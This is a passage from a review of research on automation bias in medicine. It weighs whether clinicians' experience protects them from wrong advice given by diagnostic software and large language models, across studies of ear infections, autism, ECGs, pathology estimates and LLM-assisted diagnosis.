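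Experience gave no protection when measured by the excess error rate. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in the most experienced group, more than in any other, because these doctors had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. They were still the most accurate group when given wrong advice. Results from the same three pictures can therefore suggest either that experience slightly reduces automation bias or that it has no effect, depending on the measure.

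When the AI agreed with a right first answer, participants still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, compared with 54% when the AI disagreed. The 9% is a rough estimate of how often they would have switched without wrong advice, so wrong advice probably caused most of the negative consultations. The true rate for the pictures with wrong advice could be higher than 9%, because those pictures were harder. It could also be lower, because the counts for pictures with right advice don't match the published accuracy (they imply 78% correct with AI, while the accuracy table gives 83%).

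That mismatch also makes the harmful-rejection ratios less reliable. Taken at face value, they show that experienced doctors accepted correct advice more readily than students did, but Hedman and colleagues did not test these differences either. Goddard's experienced general practitioners, by contrast, changed fewer answers overall. Judging better when to accept advice would be more useful protection than a general reluctance to change one's mind.

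The three pictures showed a normal ear, an ear with fluid and an acute infection. Judging by its published sensitivity and specificity, the AI probably reported an acute infection in the first two and missed the one in the third. Accepting this wrong advice would have meant two commission errors and one omission error. The results combine all three pictures, so they can't show whether experience helped with one kind of error more than the other.

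### An autism tool and four decisions by trainees

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested working software on real medical records. Their tool underlines sentences in a child's notes that match the official criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests whether the child meets the diagnosis. The researchers wanted clinicians to see the evidence before deciding, rather than an explanation of the AI's decision afterwards.

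The 21 participants ranged from medical students to practising paediatric clinicians. Each reviewed four children's records, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the eight children in the study, the researchers had chosen records on which the software's initial suggestion was wrong.

| Correct decisions | Still in training | Fully trained | All |
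|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| With a correct suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| With an incorrect suggestion | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The trainees seem to have relied on the software whether it was right or wrong, while the fully trained clinicians did about as well either way. Leroy and colleagues report that this difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.031). They conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but can also lead clinicians to dismiss good advice.

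However, the 0% figure comes from four decisions. The published test treats all the decisions as independent, although each clinician made two with the software. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between trainees and trained clinicians when the suggestion was wrong. The evidence that trained clinicians rejected good advice is weaker still. They were right in 9 of 16 decisions with a correct suggestion and 15 of 22 without the software, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

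Trainees and trained clinicians were about equally accurate without the software, so a difference in measured skill does not obviously explain the results. But nobody judged the same child with and without the software, and the two groups may not have seen equally difficult cases.

The trainees could not rely on their confidence to spot their mistakes. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), their confidence averaged 0.70 without the software and 1.15 with it. In the four decisions where they were all wrong, it averaged 1.25. The trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed, from 1.45 without the software to 1.50 with it.

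One of the two misjudged children, whom the researchers called River, had autism, but the software suggested otherwise. Failing to refer River after this false-negative advice would normally count as an omission error. Two of six clinicians made the right decision about River with the software, compared with three of six without it. Among trainees, neither of the two with the software decided correctly, compared with three of the four without it.

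The researchers had also mistakenly left a sentence in River's notes saying that the child had autism. Anyone who missed or overruled that sentence because of the software made a serious error. But a clinician might have read it and reasonably decided that a child who already had a diagnosis didn't need a referral to get one, and the scoring would have counted that as a mistake too.

The main results combine River with the other misjudged child, so they don't separate omission errors from commission errors. The design also can't identify negative consultations, because clinicians who used the software gave no answer before using it. Participants could also move a slider that made the software stricter or more lenient, which could change its suggestion, so some may not have kept the wrong suggestion on the screen while they decided.

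### Wrong computer readings of ECGs

Doctors have worked with fallible computer readings of ECGs for decades. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti used ECGs as a case study of how decision support can cause mistakes. Southern and colleagues examined treatment as well as diagnosis in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009). Goddard included their error rates in her pooled estimate.

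The participants were 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine, who heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

The false reading had no significant effect on how residents interpreted the ECG, but it made them more likely to choose revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart (30% with the false reading, 10% without). The gap was present even among residents who had diagnosed ischaemia themselves (54% with, 25% without).

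The computer may have given these residents the confidence to act on their own misreading. Most of the imaging experiments would miss this effect because they score only the diagnosis. The error was clearly one of commission. The experiment shows that trainees are vulnerable, but it used a single ECG and tested only residents, so it doesn't show whether specialists are less vulnerable.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) tested 15 doctors training in cardiology and 15 training in other branches of internal medicine. It found that a single computer diagnosis raised accuracy when it was right and substantially reduced it when it was wrong. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) compared the two groups using 9,000 ECG readings, apparently from the same experiment. When the computer's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43% among the cardiology trainees and by 59% among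 the others, who also agreed with the computer more often.

This is reasonable evidence that specialist knowledge helps, since each doctor read many ECGs, unlike the participants in the ear and autism studies. How much it helps is unclear, because the drop in accuracy may be measured from accuracy with a correct computer diagnosis instead of an unaided baseline. Both groups were still in training, so the study compares specialties, not junior and senior doctors. Fully trained cardiologists might do better than either group.

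The comparison by specialty uses a single accuracy score, so it can't separate commission errors from omission errors.

Commission errors occur in routine care as well as in experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care for whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders, which doctors often treat with drugs that prevent blood clots (anticoagulants). The report was false for 89 patients. Physicians failed to correct it for 36 of them, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately.

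The physicians therefore overruled the software in more than half of the false reports, a better record than the experienced doctors had in the ear study. They had a patient's history to consult and a real decision to make, but the two tasks are too different to compare closely. The study had no unaided baseline, so it is unclear how many of the 36 mistakes the physicians would have made without the software. The researchers also could not count omission errors in patients whose rhythm disorder the software had missed, because they started from patients in whom it had found a problem.

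### Tumour estimates and anchoring

Some of what researchers count as automation bias may instead be anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one. People who move towards a machine's wrong answer may therefore not be trusting the machine as such. Rosbach and colleagues examined anchoring in their experiment with 28 pathology experts.

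The experts recorded their unaided estimates for 20 images two weeks before they saw the AI's. In the second round, the screen also marked the cells the AI had detected. The AI was a working system, and about half of its estimates were very accurate, while the rest had substantial errors.

To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues had to define when an estimated percentage was right. They used a threshold of 25%, the tumour content that one kind of DNA test requires, and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. By this standard, the experts switched from right to wrong with the AI in 38 of 560 judgments, the rate of about 7% mentioned earlier, and from wrong to right in 29.

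The AI thus seems to have done slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, with their typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both results are possible because most improvements did not move an estimate across the 25% line.

To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each expert's second estimate as a weighted combination of the first estimate and the AI's:

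*second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate*

Suppose the true value is 20%, a pathologist first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 40%. Ignoring the constant, the model predicts a second estimate of about 29%. This is less than halfway to the AI's figure but above the 25% threshold, so it counts as a negative consultation. If the true value and first estimate were 60% and the AI's estimate was 90%, the shift would be larger in absolute terms, but the second estimate would still count as right.

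Counting negative consultations captures only changes that cross a threshold, while the model measures how far estimates move, whether or not the change matters for the patient. Neither measure separates the two causes. The pathologist who ended at 29% might have partly trusted the AI, or might have been drawn towards a number on the screen, whatever its source. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias.

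An experiment could separate them by telling some participants that the same number came from a colleague or was random. The chest X-ray experiment with 265 doctors did something similar with diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them about as often when it was labelled as coming from a human as when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Estimates of a percentage might be more open to anchoring than diagnoses are, because people can move part of the way towards a suggested number but can't partly accept a diagnosis.

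Rosbach and colleagues note that it can be rational to give independent advice a weight of about 50%. The experts seem to have had some sense of when the AI was wrong. They gave its estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

### Would the estimates have moved without the AI?

The biggest weakness of the anchoring result is that nobody made a second estimate without the AI. The experts' and the AI's estimates were based on the same images. Because of regression to the mean, an expert whose first estimate was much too low would tend to give a higher one two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was roughly right, the expert would appear to move towards it even without seeing it.

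This probably inflates the AI's weight in the model, most of all when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. That may explain part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30. Some of the 38 negative consultations could also be chance changes by experts who were unsure whether an image was just above or below 25%. The background rate of switching in the ear study was 9%, so such changes are common enough to matter.

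If the AI overestimates the tumour content, a pathologist may send a sample with too few tumour cells for a DNA test, and the test may miss a mutation. If it underestimates the content, the pathologist may judge an adequate sample insufficient. These mistakes correspond roughly to commission and omission errors, but Rosbach and colleagues counted them together. Because the AI gave an estimate for every image, the experiment did not test what happens when an aid gives no estimate.

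### Time pressure, confidence and years in pathology

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 judgments both with and without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made negative consultations more severe, because the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

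There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI in general. The researchers measured reliance as follows:

*reliance = distance moved from first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance left to the AI's estimate)*

A score of 0 means the expert repeated their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. The average score was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it (p = 0.017).

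Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by about 0.03 for each step on a five-point scale (p = 0.050). Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per step. Confidence might make people less careful about the AI's advice, or seeing that their estimate matched the AI's might make them more confident.

More experienced experts also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided them into four groups, from under 5 years in the field to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 from each group to the next (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. But only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years in the field, while 15 had more than 15, so the result is weak evidence about beginners.

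It also doesn't show that experience protected anyone from wrong advice, because the analysis covered all the AI's estimates, good and bad, and the researchers did not compare negative consultations by experience.

The reliance score also counts any change as reliance, a flaw that could produce the effect of experience by itself. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist's second estimate is 10%. The pathologist has moved away from the AI but scores 0.25. Someone who ignores the AI will still score above zero if their estimates vary from one fortnight to the next. If experienced pathologists are more consistent, they will appear to rely less on the AI than their junior colleagues do, even if it influences both groups equally.

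## Physicians and medical students using large language models

Pathologists who see an AI's percentage can move their own estimates part of the way towards it. A doctor who consults a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets written advice that may list several diagnoses, give the evidence for each, and recommend tests and treatments. The doctor can accept some of these statements and reject others.

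### How one answer can lead to both errors

Written advice can add a false finding, leave out the right diagnosis, or do both, whereas an alert or a risk score can be wrong in only one direction at a time. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan looked thorough, but it recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomised trial had found to increase deaths. Following that advice would be a commission error. The plan also relied mainly on drugs to lower the pressure inside the skull and mentioned draining fluid only as a possible extra. These patients need the drainage, so a doctor who left it out would be making an omission error.

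Gaps in an LLM's written advice may be especially hard to notice. A prescribing system runs a fixed set of checks, which its users can learn. When a diagnosis is missing from an LLM's answer, the doctor can't tell whether the evidence counted against it or the model never produced it.

The advice also depends on what the doctor types, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. Schwartz and colleagues describe a test in which ChatGPT did not challenge a request for take-home antibiotic tablets for a patient in severe respiratory failure. A language model can therefore repeat a doctor's own mistake in what looks like a second opinion, which a fixed alert can't do. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that fluent, confident prose might make automation bias more likely, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

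### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, to test how 44 physicians in Pakistan respond when an LLM's advice contains errors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

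Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the original recommendations and 22 to receive versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

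According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, gave findings for and against each diagnosis, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. "Diagnostic accuracy" is the percentage of available points that a physician earned.

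| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 76.1% score for the top diagnosis includes half marks for reasonable alternatives, so it is not the share of cases that physicians got right.

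These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in diagnostic accuracy would be about 23 points on the cases with errors. Physicians in the flawed-advice group would then have scored around 62% on those cases. The gap was presumably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

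It is much less clear how much of this gap is harm from the flawed advice, because every physician had access to AI advice and the trial therefore has no unaided baseline. In an earlier study by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians trained to use AI scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one, according to Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, physicians without any advice would have scored about 56%, slightly less than the 62% or so with flawed advice. The whole gap could therefore in principle reflect the lack of correct advice, though the cases may have differed too much for this comparison to be reliable.

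After 20 hours of training, flawed advice still led physicians in the trial to make errors, much as training failed to eliminate errors in the cockpit studies. The trial can't show whether the training reduced errors, because every participant had received it. The scoring also combines commission and omission errors, since physicians lost points both for accepting a false diagnosis and for leaving out a true one.

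Neither the trial's abstract nor its public registration includes a comparison by years of practice. With 22 physicians in each group, such a comparison could have detected only a very large effect of experience.

### Automation bias or ordinary bad information?

The gap in scores may be an effect of bad information from any source, rather than of automation bias. A physician who gets a wrong opinion from a respected colleague will probably do worse too.

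The trial is vulnerable to this objection because of how the researchers measured the bias. In the AEA RCT Registry entry, a larger gap in scores counts as a sign of stronger automation bias. By that standard, textbook misprints that lowered readers' scores would also count as causing automation bias.

To test whether the effect is specific to automation, researchers would need a control group that received the same flawed recommendations but believed a human colleague had written them. If that group's scores fell just as far, the effect would not be specific to automation. A group with no advice would also show how much of the gap in scores came from flawed advice doing harm. The 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection that the effect is not specific to automation, because doctors followed wrong advice about as often when it was labeled as coming from an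 AI as when it was labeled as coming from a radiologist. However, physicians may regard ChatGPT differently from the invented product in that experiment.

It is reasonable to call it automation bias when physicians rely on an automated answer instead of weighing the evidence themselves, even if they would have trusted a colleague just as much. But the trial's main outcomes are scores, not records of what physicians checked, so they don't show whether physicians stopped weighing the evidence. A physician who examined the flawed advice carefully and found it convincing would get the same low score as one who copied it.

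*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish experiment in which 13 family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. As a control, in a random selection of consultations, the software generated its suggestions as usual but hid them from the doctor.

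| Consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consultations | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

Doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestion. Some cases may have misled both. The assistant also received only the answers to questions the doctor asked, so it could miss whatever the doctor failed to ask about. The rate of matching errors was an adjusted 17 percentage points higher when doctors saw the suggestion, but the confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so the increase could be due to chance.

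The hidden suggestions provide an unaided baseline, but not a comparison with human advice. Without that baseline, doctors would have appeared to adopt the AI's mistakes 57% of the time, when the effect of seeing them was probably much smaller.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors for all participants. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of LLM training.

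One group of physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, then a numerical accuracy rating and a colour-coded traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

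If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, it amounts to about 15 points on each. But the cues might also have encouraged physicians to accept correct recommendations, and the abstract does not report results separately for flawed and correct cases. It also does not compare physicians by experience.

The traffic light's warnings also showed physicians the specific cases to check, which general training can't do. The light's usefulness depends on whether the other three models can detect an error. That may be easier with planted errors than with errors a model makes on its own, because models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. A green light on a shared mistake could make automation bias worse.

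### Lists, reasoning and citations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases with CT or MRI images.

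| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over those without an LLM | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a wrong first diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Followed a correct first diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |

The ranges in the bottom two rows depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

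Radiologists who saw a list of five options seem to have been much more likely to follow wrong advice. This is surprising, since a list should encourage doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, which discourages people from considering other options, and that step-by-step reasoning lets a radiologist find the faulty step.

However, GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in the list format, five when it gave only a diagnosis and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The cases it got wrong only in the list format may also have been ones that radiologists tend to get wrong. Spitzer and colleagues counted any answer that matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis as following it, and the Spanish experiment shows how often such matches can occur without any influence. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning also came from GPT-4 being right more often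 in that format. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Those given step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than those given a list or working without an LLM, whether they had less or more than 12 years in the field. This breakdown covers only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the more experienced group was better at rejecting GPT-4's mistakes.

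Citations could in theory make errors easier to catch, since the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant built on the model Llama-4 Scout that cited passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

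In 48 decisions, physicians whose first answer was right saw a wrong answer from the assistant, and they abandoned their own answer in 17 of these (35%). When the assistant agreed with a right first answer, physicians switched to a wrong one only about 1% of the time, so the wrong advice probably caused most of the 17 changes.

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, but in only two of the other 25. The citations may have falsely reassured them by covering the right disease without establishing the specific claim. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, and physicians rated them after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the cited passages more generously.

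Twenty of the 46 physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency, and only three were still residents, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. The 48 decisions are too few to show whether senior physicians were better at resisting wrong answers.

### Second-year medical students

The least experienced participants in any of these LLM studies were 185 second-year medical students, who had not yet begun clinical placements. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*) gave them a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. The study's abstract does not name the model.

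Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst before using the chatbot gained the most. Regression to the mean could explain part of that pattern, but there was no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI to show how much.

The study's closest measure of negative consultations is the 26 students (14% of the class) whose accuracy worsened. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so some of these students may have misunderstood good advice or changed their minds for other reasons.

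Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because students rated how much the AI had affected them, not whether it had helped. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot should call it influential whether the change made the ranking better or worse.

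The Spanish doctors showed a similar pattern when grouped by measured skill. The assistant improved accuracy by 35 percentage points among the quarter who did worst without it, and made no clear difference among the best quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues measured skill from the same unaided consultations they used as the baseline, which exaggerates the gains of the weakest doctors. Neither study shows whether weaker or less experienced people lose more accuracy when the AI is wrong.

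### Newer models and rarer mistakes

Developers have since released newer models than those tested. This matters less for the trials with planted errors, because the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong. In practice, a more accurate model gives physicians fewer wrong answers to follow, but it may give them less reason to check, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

The nephrology trial of GPT-5 by Bentegeac and colleagues appears to show almost no harm. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, listed up to three diagnoses for each complex case. The AI group answered each case alone, then again after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. When GPT-5 was right, they corrected 85 of 178 wrong answers. The paper reports that only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

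The 69 almost certainly includes every answer that was right at first, even those GPT-5 agreed with. The published percentages imply about 270 answers in the AI group, of which about 68 were right before the suggestion. GPT-5 was correct 77.1% of the time, so it would have made only about 60 wrong suggestions, and many of those must have gone to participants who were already wrong. If ten of the initially right answers were followed by a wrong suggestion, for example, the rate of negative consultations would be 10%, not 1.5%.

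The scoring also made such losses unlikely, because an answer counted as right if any of the three diagnoses was correct. A physician with a free space could add GPT-5's wrong suggestion without losing credit, but might still order the wrong test first because of it.

Bentegeac and colleagues found that the benefit of AI did not differ significantly by years of experience, board certification or how often participants used LLMs, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out such differences. Median experience was 10 years in the AI group and 15 in the other, and only 11 of the 97 participants were still in training, so the trial provides little evidence about beginners.

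## Why experience protects in some studies and not in others

Very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, but the most experienced doctors in the ear infection study lost as much accuracy as the students. Results like these conflict partly because following an aid is often sensible, and more often so for people who are less accurate on their own.

### When a weaker reader should defer

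Take a yes-or-no diagnosis in which half the patients have the disease and the aid is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the aid and the reader err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the aid's accuracy and *r* the reader's, the chance that it is the aid is:

*chance that the aid is right = a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]*

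For a reader who is 70% accurate, this is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. For one who is 95% accurate, it is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. If they have no other information and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, only the weaker reader should accept the aid's answer.

Over 1,000 cases, the weaker reader would make 300 errors working alone but only 100 by always following the aid. The aid would be wrong in all 100 of those cases, and the reader would have got 70 of them right alone. An experiment limited to wrong-advice cases would therefore show severe automation bias in someone whose total errors had fallen by two-thirds. The stronger reader would make 50 errors working alone and 100 by always following the aid.

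In their scoping review, Jackson and colleagues use a similar idea, "appropriate trust", to interpret mixed findings on expertise. Experts generally trusted AI less than other clinicians did and had less to gain from it, so the reviewers consider each group's trust well matched to its need. They are less optimistic about individuals, who often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

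Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a particular case. A reader who is 95% accurate overall may have only a 60% chance of being right about a faint shadow. If the aid is still 90% accurate on such images, it will be right in 86% of disagreements, so even this reader should defer to it. If the aid is also 60% accurate on them, it will be right in only 50%. Good readers will therefore sometimes be misled even when they defer for sensible reasons, mostly on hard cases.

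### When the reader and the aid make the same mistakes

In practice, a person's errors are rarely independent of the software's, because a blurred image or an unusual patient can mislead both. The table keeps everyone's accuracy the same but increases, by an invented amount, how often the readers make the same errors as the aid.

| Per 1,000 cases | Weaker reader, independent errors | Weaker reader, shared errors | Stronger reader, independent errors | Stronger reader, shared errors |
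|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| Only the aid right | 270 | 220 | 45 | 10 |
| Only the reader right | 70 | 20 | 95 | 60 |
| Chance that the aid is right when they disagree | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Chance that both are right when they agree | 95% | 89% | 99% | 96% |

When a reader and the aid disagree, the more accurate of the two is still the better one to believe, even if they share many errors. However much their errors overlap, the aid alone is right in 200 more cases than the weaker reader alone, and in 50 fewer than the stronger reader alone. But as the overlap grows, disagreements become rarer and the less accurate party is more likely to be the one at fault in them. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that the shared answer is correct.

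Shared errors also reduce how much automation bias an experiment can detect. A weaker reader who always defers loses 70 correct answers if errors are independent, but only 20 if they are shared. Wrong advice will therefore seem to do less harm on cases that people find hard than on easy ones. The eardrum pictures with wrong advice were harder than the rest, whereas Bernstein and colleagues chose chest X-rays that radiologists were likely to get right.

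Hard cases can even make experience look harmful. If both readers in the table followed all the wrong advice, they would be equally credulous, but the stronger reader would lose 60 correct answers to shared errors and the weaker one 20.

### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998. They wanted to explain why large professional firms had largely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier, and when professionals would rely on such systems. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) restated and expanded the theory in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*.

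The theory predicts that people with little experience rely on an aid most, and that reliance falls as they gain moderate experience. Among more experienced people, it predicts more reliance when the task is complex, when they know the aid well and when its reasoning resembles how they think an expert would work.

Reliance here means taking the aid's processes and output into account in one's own decision, which includes accepting good advice. The theory separately predicts that when an aid contains expertise its user lacks, less expert users are more likely to make a poor decision. Novices may enter poor information, and they don't know enough to judge whether the output is reasonable.

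This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which the weaker reader gains most from deferring, but that calculation assumes the aid is equally accurate for every user. This is roughly true of software that analyses a mammogram, but not of a language model, whose accuracy depends on what the doctor types. A novice may therefore gain a lot from the mammogram software but much less from the language model.

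Sutton and colleagues cite supporting evidence from several professions. In tax work, novices made harmful decisions in response to some system prompts, while more experienced people considered the prompts without overreacting. In a study of insolvency professionals, an intelligent system increased novices' biases, but experts used its advice to moderate theirs. In an experiment on detecting deception, novices relied on the aid much more than experts did, although the experts did not look up the information explaining its reasoning.

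They also count Goddard's experiment with general practitioners as support, noting that the more experienced doctors were less affected. Those doctors did change their answers less often, but they did not clearly have fewer negative consultations, so her results support the prediction about reliance better than the one about harm.

Clinical studies don't consistently support even the prediction that experts rely less on AI. Jackson and colleagues could examine the relationship between expertise and clinicians' decisions in ten studies. Five found that experts agreed with the AI or moved towards its advice less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship.

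The 2022 version of the theory also suggests that experts might lose their protection if they let the system handle cases without them, because their skills fade and they become more like novices. Sutton and colleagues describe a company that introduced tax-planning software and discontinued it a few years later. By then, the staff who used to do the work no longer could. Years of service are therefore a poor measure of expertise if an aid did most of the work during those years.

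### Confidence, trust and judging the advice

Experience may also protect people by making them more confident in their own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues cite 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray, who found that people are more likely to go along with automation when they trust it more than themselves. The inexperienced mammogram readers, who trusted the AI far more than themselves, fit this description.

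The scoping review offers some evidence that confidence is part of the explanation. In four of the five studies of expertise and attitudes, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Two studies found that less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own, and another found that people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Goddard's experienced doctors changed fewer of their answers even though they were no more confident in them than less experienced doctors were.

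Confidence protects against errors only if people feel less sure when they are more likely to be wrong, and an AI's answer can weaken that link. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians judged difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

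Trusting an aid less is also different from judging its advice well. Suppose one doctor accepts 20% of the advice that contradicts her first answer, whether it is right or wrong. Another accepts 20% of the wrong advice but 60% of the right advice. Both abandon the same share of their correct answers, so they would get the same result in a study that counts only harmful switches, even though the second doctor corrects three times as large a share of her mistakes.

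Experience could produce doctors who respond to right and wrong advice in much the same way, or doctors who can tell the two apart. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment were close to the first kind, because wrong advice changed their answers almost as often as right advice did. The advanced radiology residents that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested were closer to the second, because they had much less confidence in the AI's estimate when it was wrong.

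Few researchers directly measure how well people judge whether AI advice is correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Most of those asked people how much they trusted the AI, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Experts who report less trust may be better at judging advice, or they may just be harder to persuade.

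### Rejecting a false claim and finding a missed problem

When an aid gives a false positive, people know what to check. An experienced radiologist, for example, can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless blood vessel. When the aid misses something, the same knowledge helps only if the radiologist looks in the right place and thinks of the right problem.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, a student could check a false alert by opening one entry in the drug reference, but might have to open eight to find a danger that the software had missed in a long list of medicines. An experienced prescriber would know some of the dangers without looking them up, but would still have to consider each medicine.

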